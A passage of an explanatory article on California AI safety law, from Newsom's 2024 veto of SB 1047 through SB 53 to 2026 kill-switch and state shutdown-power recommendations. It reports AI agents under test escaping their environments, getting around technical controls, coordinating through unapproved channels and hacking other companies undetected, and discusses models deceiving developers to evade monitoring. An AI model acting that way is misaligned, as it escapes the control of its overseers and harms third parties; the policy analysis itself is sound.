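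Gomes's own solution is to build oversight into the hardware. Chips would keep verifiable records of training runs and limit large unapproved jobs, and an international body would oversee the system, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. Such chips might restrict the use of downloaded copies that SB 1047's shutdown duty did not cover. But Gomes acknowledges that older hardware would lack the controls, and that a system able to check what people run on their own machines raises civil liberties questions. It would also have trouble with the cheap modifications he worries about, because a limit high enough to leave ordinary users alone would probably not stop a job that costs $80.

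## Why did Newsom veto the bill, and then ask for a kill switch in 2026?

Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it selected models by size and cost, which he considered a poor guide to danger. He did not mention open source, modified copies or shutdown in his veto message. By September 2026, AI agents being tested at leading companies had escaped and hacked other organisations, and he asked his officials how the state could require a kill switch. In November they recommended a power that would go further than the bill's shutdown duty, because state officials could order a shutdown themselves.

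### The reasons in the veto message

Newsom (2024) began his message of September 29 with the industry's importance to California, home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He pointed to more than a dozen other AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days. His objections to SB 1047 then came in this order:

1. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous or more so, and the public could gain "a false sense of security". The bill might also hold back useful innovation.
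2. It took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. It applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.
3. It did not rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, by which he apparently meant a study of how their abilities were developing.

He also agreed with Wiener on several points, writing that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

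Newsom's objection that the bill covered only the largest models has some merit. DeepSeek trained V3, the basis of its R1 model, with about 3 percent of the operations that SB 1047 required for coverage, and small biological models can be a concern at a tiny fraction of that threshold. But this is a reason to regulate more models, and the veto left California with no such rules for models of any size. Wiener had limited the bill to expensive models largely to answer people who feared for startups and open-source developers, so Newsom was criticising a limit that the bill's critics had asked for. A law that covered small, specialised models would have placed duties on many more of the people who publish weights.

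Newsom's second objection resembles Andrew Ng and Jeremy Howard's argument that the state should regulate uses instead of models. It has the same weakness for published weights, since the developer does not know where a downloaded copy will run. The remark about basic functions was also misleading, because the bill put duties on the company that trained a model, not on a business that used it to sort email. Mowshowitz answered in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a line-by-line commentary, that the required safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That understates the bill, which also required outside audits and forbade the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

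### Did the open-source campaign move him?

On September 17, twelve days before the veto, Newsom appeared on stage with Salesforce head Marc Benioff at the company's Dreamforce conference. He worried that the bill could have a chilling effect, particularly on the open-source community. He also distinguished between demonstrable and hypothetical risks, and said he could not solve for everything.

These remarks show that Newsom had heard the campaign's central claim and took it seriously enough to repeat it in public, but not that it determined his decision. The Hill described weeks of doubt about what he would do, and he could have been mentioning one of several considerations.

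Newsom's veto message does not mention open source, and it is unclear why. His staff may have read the enrolled bill and found the open-source objection weaker than it had sounded. By then the shutdown duty covered only models a developer directly controlled, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. Or Newsom may still have shared the objection but treated it as part of a general concern about innovation, which is broad enough to include open release.

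Newsom then announced that a group of experts, including Fei-Fei Li, would help the state develop "workable guardrails", according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*. Li had been one of the best-known critics of the bill's effect on open source. Choosing her suggests that Newsom trusted that side of the debate, although she was also an obvious candidate for any Californian panel on AI.

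The open-source campaign probably influenced Newsom, but nobody can show from the public record that its argument was the reason for the veto. His first written objection even suggests that it wasn't, since meeting that objection would have meant regulating smaller developers.

### Wiener's answer and the rival explanations

Wiener replied that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He denied that it ignored the evidence, saying that leading AI researchers had helped shape it. He told KQED that the bill dealt with harms "people are trying to perpetrate today", such as shutting down the electric grid, and that the question was whether AI would make such harms easier to carry out. Nathan Calvin called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a statement on Wiener's California Senate website.

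The Legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had won 30 votes in the Senate but only 48 in the Assembly, and legislators did not attempt an override.

Many people preferred a political explanation to the one Newsom gave. Andreessen Horowitz had hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. Nancy Pelosi and eight other Democrats in Congress had opposed the bill, and a governor with national ambitions had reason to stay on good terms with them and with technology donors. This evidence is all circumstantial, and Newsom also signed AI bills on deepfakes and privacy that month, so he was not simply refusing to regulate the industry.

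A year after the veto, Newsom signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute but much lighter duties. That suggests he objected more to SB 1047's heavy duties, and the thin evidence for them in 2024, than to its use of training compute to select models.

### The expert report of June 2025

In June 2025, the group Newsom had convened published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Li led the group with Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who then headed the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The group offered principles for legislators to use but took no position "for or against any particular piece of legislation", as quoted in *California Takes Another Crack at Regulating AI*.

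Their approach came to be known as "trust but verify". Companies would publish how they manage risk and report what goes wrong, and outsiders would check. The group judged training compute the most attractive cost-based threshold, though better in combination with other measures. This was a more favorable view of SB 1047's method than Newsom's. The experts also wrote that the evidence of danger had grown since their March draft, because newer models could contribute more to the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

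The report included neither of the two rules at the centre of the open-source dispute. TechRepublic found that it kept SB 1047's idea of protecting whistleblowers but did not mention a kill switch. Mehta Stein and Harris (2025) complained in *California Governor’s Report Sidesteps AI Liability* that the report avoided the question of who should pay when AI causes harm, which they considered critical to a balanced approach. Liability had been the hardest question about modified copies, and the report gave legislators little help with it, though a group asked for principles could reasonably leave that choice to the Legislature.

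### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Wiener wrote both bills. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and described its approach as light-touch and based on transparency.

| | SB 1047, enrolled text | SB 53 |
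|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a new model | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | More than 10^26 operations |
| Who has the main duties | Any developer of a covered model | A developer with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Shutdown | Ability to stop every copy the developer controls | No requirement |
| Later fine-tuning | New covered model from 3 × 10^25 operations and above $10 million | Counts towards the 10^26 |
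| Copies that others modify | Reasonable care before release | No separate duty |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of the training run's computing cost, 30 percent for a later violation | $1 million per violation |

The Legislature dropped the shutdown requirement in two steps. SB 1047 would have required developers to implement a shutdown capability, but the shutdown clause in a July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required only disclosure, as the committee explained. The signed law has no shutdown requirement, though a large developer could include a shutdown plan in its mandatory description of how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

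SB 53 also has no category like "covered model derivative". Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights counts as deployment. A large developer must therefore publish a report on the model, with a summary of its risk assessment, by the time it releases the weights. The law does not require the developer to test what others could do by fine-tuning the model, unless it has promised such tests in its published safety framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow.

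The new law does better than SB 1047 on heavy further training. In the final text of the California Legislature's *SB 53*, the computation that counts towards 10^26 includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Take the company that downloads Llama 3.1 405B and trains it with another 7 × 10^25 operations:

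3.8 × 10^25 + 7 × 10^25 = 1.08 × 10^26 operations

The result passes the threshold, whereas SB 1047 would apparently have missed it because the starting model was not covered.

It is still unclear who counts as the developer under SB 53, which defines a "frontier developer" partly by how much computing that person has used or intends to use. The second company used only 7 × 10^25 operations itself. Counting Meta's computing toward that company's total would close the gap, but the same rule would make a frontier developer of a student who spent $50 fine-tuning a much larger published model, since the original run alone would exceed the threshold. To avoid that result, a court would probably count only each person's own computing, which would leave the two-company gap open. Either way, the revenue condition would spare the student the heaviest duties.

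That condition also means that a startup with little revenue would have few duties under SB 53, even if it had raised billions of dollars and trained an enormous model. The same startup would have had to meet all of SB 1047's requirements.

Industry pressure explains part of the difference between the two bills. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology companies had lobbied to weaken SB 53 and that the bill lost safety and liability provisions. When Newsom signed it, his office emphasised that a state department would recommend updates every year (Governor of California, 2025). This met his demand for adaptable rules, but the law did not address his warning about smaller models.

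### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The next month, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). The company said the incident showed that capable agents without proper safeguards can get around technical controls, cooperate through unapproved channels, and take dangerous actions "no human directed".

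It was one of several such cases. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes agents from OpenAI and Anthropic leaving their test environments, reaching the open internet and attacking other companies.

State officials concluded that SB 53's reporting rule needed to change if it was to cover such events. Companies must report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines as one of four things:

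- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without permission, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

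A catastrophic risk here means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An agent that hacks a company without hurting anyone does not meet the injury threshold, and a break-in on this scale would probably do far less than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's agents might have come under the fourth heading. But lawyers could argue for months about whether a test was "designed to provoke" what happened and whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased, so a reporting rule that depends on those questions is of little use in the first days after an incident.

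*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should carry out SB 53, also urged the state to make sure that governments get enough information on serious incidents. It defended the law as a way to produce evidence when officials do not yet know which rules will work. The law does this less well if its reporting rule leaves out the most informative events.

### What changed Newsom's mind

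On September 18, 2026, Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26*. He cited apparent attempts by individuals to use AI to make biological weapons, and agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases "undetected for months". Kuang adds that a researcher had just resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, that Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slowdown, and that President Trump had dismissed such calls as a conspiracy.

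Newsom's position changed less than it seemed. In 2024 he asked for empirical evidence and said a California-only law might be justified if Congress failed to act. By September 2026 there were documented incidents he could cite, and he wrote in the order that federal action was "unfortunately" not forthcoming. He also repeated the figure about California's 32 leading AI companies, this time to introduce a call for stronger rules.

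The explanation is incomplete, though. Newsom had acknowledged the risk of waiting for evidence in his veto message, and SB 1047's reporting rule might have given the state some of this evidence earlier. He also had political reasons to act in 2026. He was about to leave office, observers widely expected him to run for president, and AI safety let him draw a contrast with Trump.

The order did not require any company to install a shutoff, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* pointed out. It gave the Government Operations Agency and the state's emergency office until November 16 to recommend changes to the law. They had to consider at least these four:

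- placing independent verification organisations inside large developers' labs for periodic audits and evaluations;
- having such organisations check the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file;
- requiring a kill switch for frontier models, with an independent organisation verifying on an ongoing basis that it works;
- adding a range of loss-of-control incidents to the reporting rule.

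### A shutdown order from the state

The state published its answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. The agency had consulted four outside experts: Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich, Gillian Hadfield and Jason Goldman. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), companies would have to develop verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

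Under the shutdown proposal, Lost Coast Outpost explains, developers of large systems would demonstrate in advance that they can shut a model down, and officials would use their own power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Without the advance demonstration, an official might order a shutdown that the company did not know how to carry out.

| | SB 1047, enrolled text | November 2026 recommendations |
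|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The developer, under its own protocol; a court could probably order it too | The company first, then state officials if it refuses |
| Which copies | Those the developer controls | The company's "models", with no stated rule for downloaded copies |
| Who verifies | An outside auditor that the developer hires, once a year | Independent organisations with a state licence, possibly assigned by the state |

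The largest difference is that the new proposal would let an official act directly. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge, and the developer would otherwise have followed conditions it had written itself. Direct action is faster, which matters when an agent is attacking other computers, but it leaves less time to discover that the official is mistaken.

Newsweek describes the planned mechanism as several layers of intervention rather than a simple on-off switch. A company might, for example, first cut an agent's internet access, then stop that agent, then withdraw the model from customers, and stop every copy only if those steps failed. SB 1047 provided only for a full shutdown. A layered system would let a company stop a rogue agent without switching off a hospital's software.

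Verification would also be harder. To check a shutdown capability properly, an auditor would need a list of every running copy, a way to trigger the shutdown, and independent measurements of how long it took and whether anything kept running. The auditor could do some of this on a small group of servers without interrupting customers. SB 1047's annual audit would have checked compliance with the shutdown duty, but the bill did not require a live demonstration.

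The people who would do this work are not yet in place. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system for certifying independent verification organisations, and his order gives the agency until May 1, 2027 to publish the criteria. Keeping auditors independent is also a problem. Rif Saurous, of the auditing nonprofit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, because they want the labs to keep working with them. To address this, the recommendations would let the state revoke licences and have it consider assigning auditors itself.

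### The missing rule for downloaded copies

None of the proposals in the governor's announcement or in Lost Coast Outpost's longer list mentions open weights, so the central dispute of 2024 remains unsettled. If a new law required companies to show that they can shut down "their models", a company that had published weights could argue that nobody can comply, and critics could revive their complaint about SB 1047 as introduced. Legislators could avoid this by copying the phrase "controlled by a developer" from the August 2024 amendments.

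With that limit, the power would have covered the Hugging Face incident, since OpenAI was running the agents. Officials would still have needed to know about it in time. The recommended deadline for reporting is 48 hours for most safety incidents and 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks. That period can only start once somebody notices the incident, so an agent that works undetected for months does not trigger a report or an order.

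The limit would also exempt any copy that a stranger has downloaded. The state could try to go further by issuing orders to cloud companies and to the websites that distribute weights. SB 1047's rule for large computing clusters is a precedent for orders to cloud companies. Both kinds of order would make a dangerous model harder to find and to run at scale, but copies on private machines, or on servers outside the state's reach, would keep working. Independent testing before deployment is therefore the recommendation that could do the most good for open-weight models, because the developer can still decide not to publish at that point.

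Another recommendation could affect open-source developers more than the shutdown power would. The governor's office wants baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Read literally, that includes a three-person company that publishes small models, which SB 1047 would not have covered. The standards might be very light for such a company, or the eventual bill might set a threshold. Otherwise, the old warning about burdens on small developers would be much more justified than it was for the enrolled text of SB 1047.

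### Support, objections and the next governor

Parag Amin, a lawyer who spoke to Newsweek, compared a kill switch to the fire extinguishers that businesses must keep for emergencies. The comparison suits a company's duty to be able to shut a model down, but it fits the state's power to order a shutdown less well, because a mistaken order could cut off many customers, including some who rely on the model for urgent work. A law would need to define an emergency, name the official who decides, and give the company a quick way to appeal.

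Newsom's own argument against SB 1047 in 2024 is also a fair objection to a kill switch. He feared that the bill would give people a false sense of security because it left out smaller models. A kill switch could do the same if the public believes that the state can stop any dangerous model, since a shutdown order would not affect a copy on a stranger's computer.

AI safety groups mostly welcomed the recommendations. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, called the report "excellent" and praised its detailed guidance on emergency shutdown authority, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing, urged Newsom to call a special session of the Legislature or use his existing powers. Anthropic was more guarded. Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 expert report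 and is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged to see the discussion of independent evaluation move forward.

Newsom told the Sacramento Press Club on November 23 that he would "love" to call a special session but needed a partner in the Legislature. Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026) reported three days later that legislative leaders had not publicly committed to one. The decision may therefore fall to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January 2027. Becerra said companies "do not get to grade their own safety" and promised to move quickly with legislators to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law".

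As of December 5, 2026, the shutdown power was still a recommendation. Legislators could not introduce new bills until they returned to Sacramento on December 7, so no bill text yet specified which copies of a model a shutdown order would cover.
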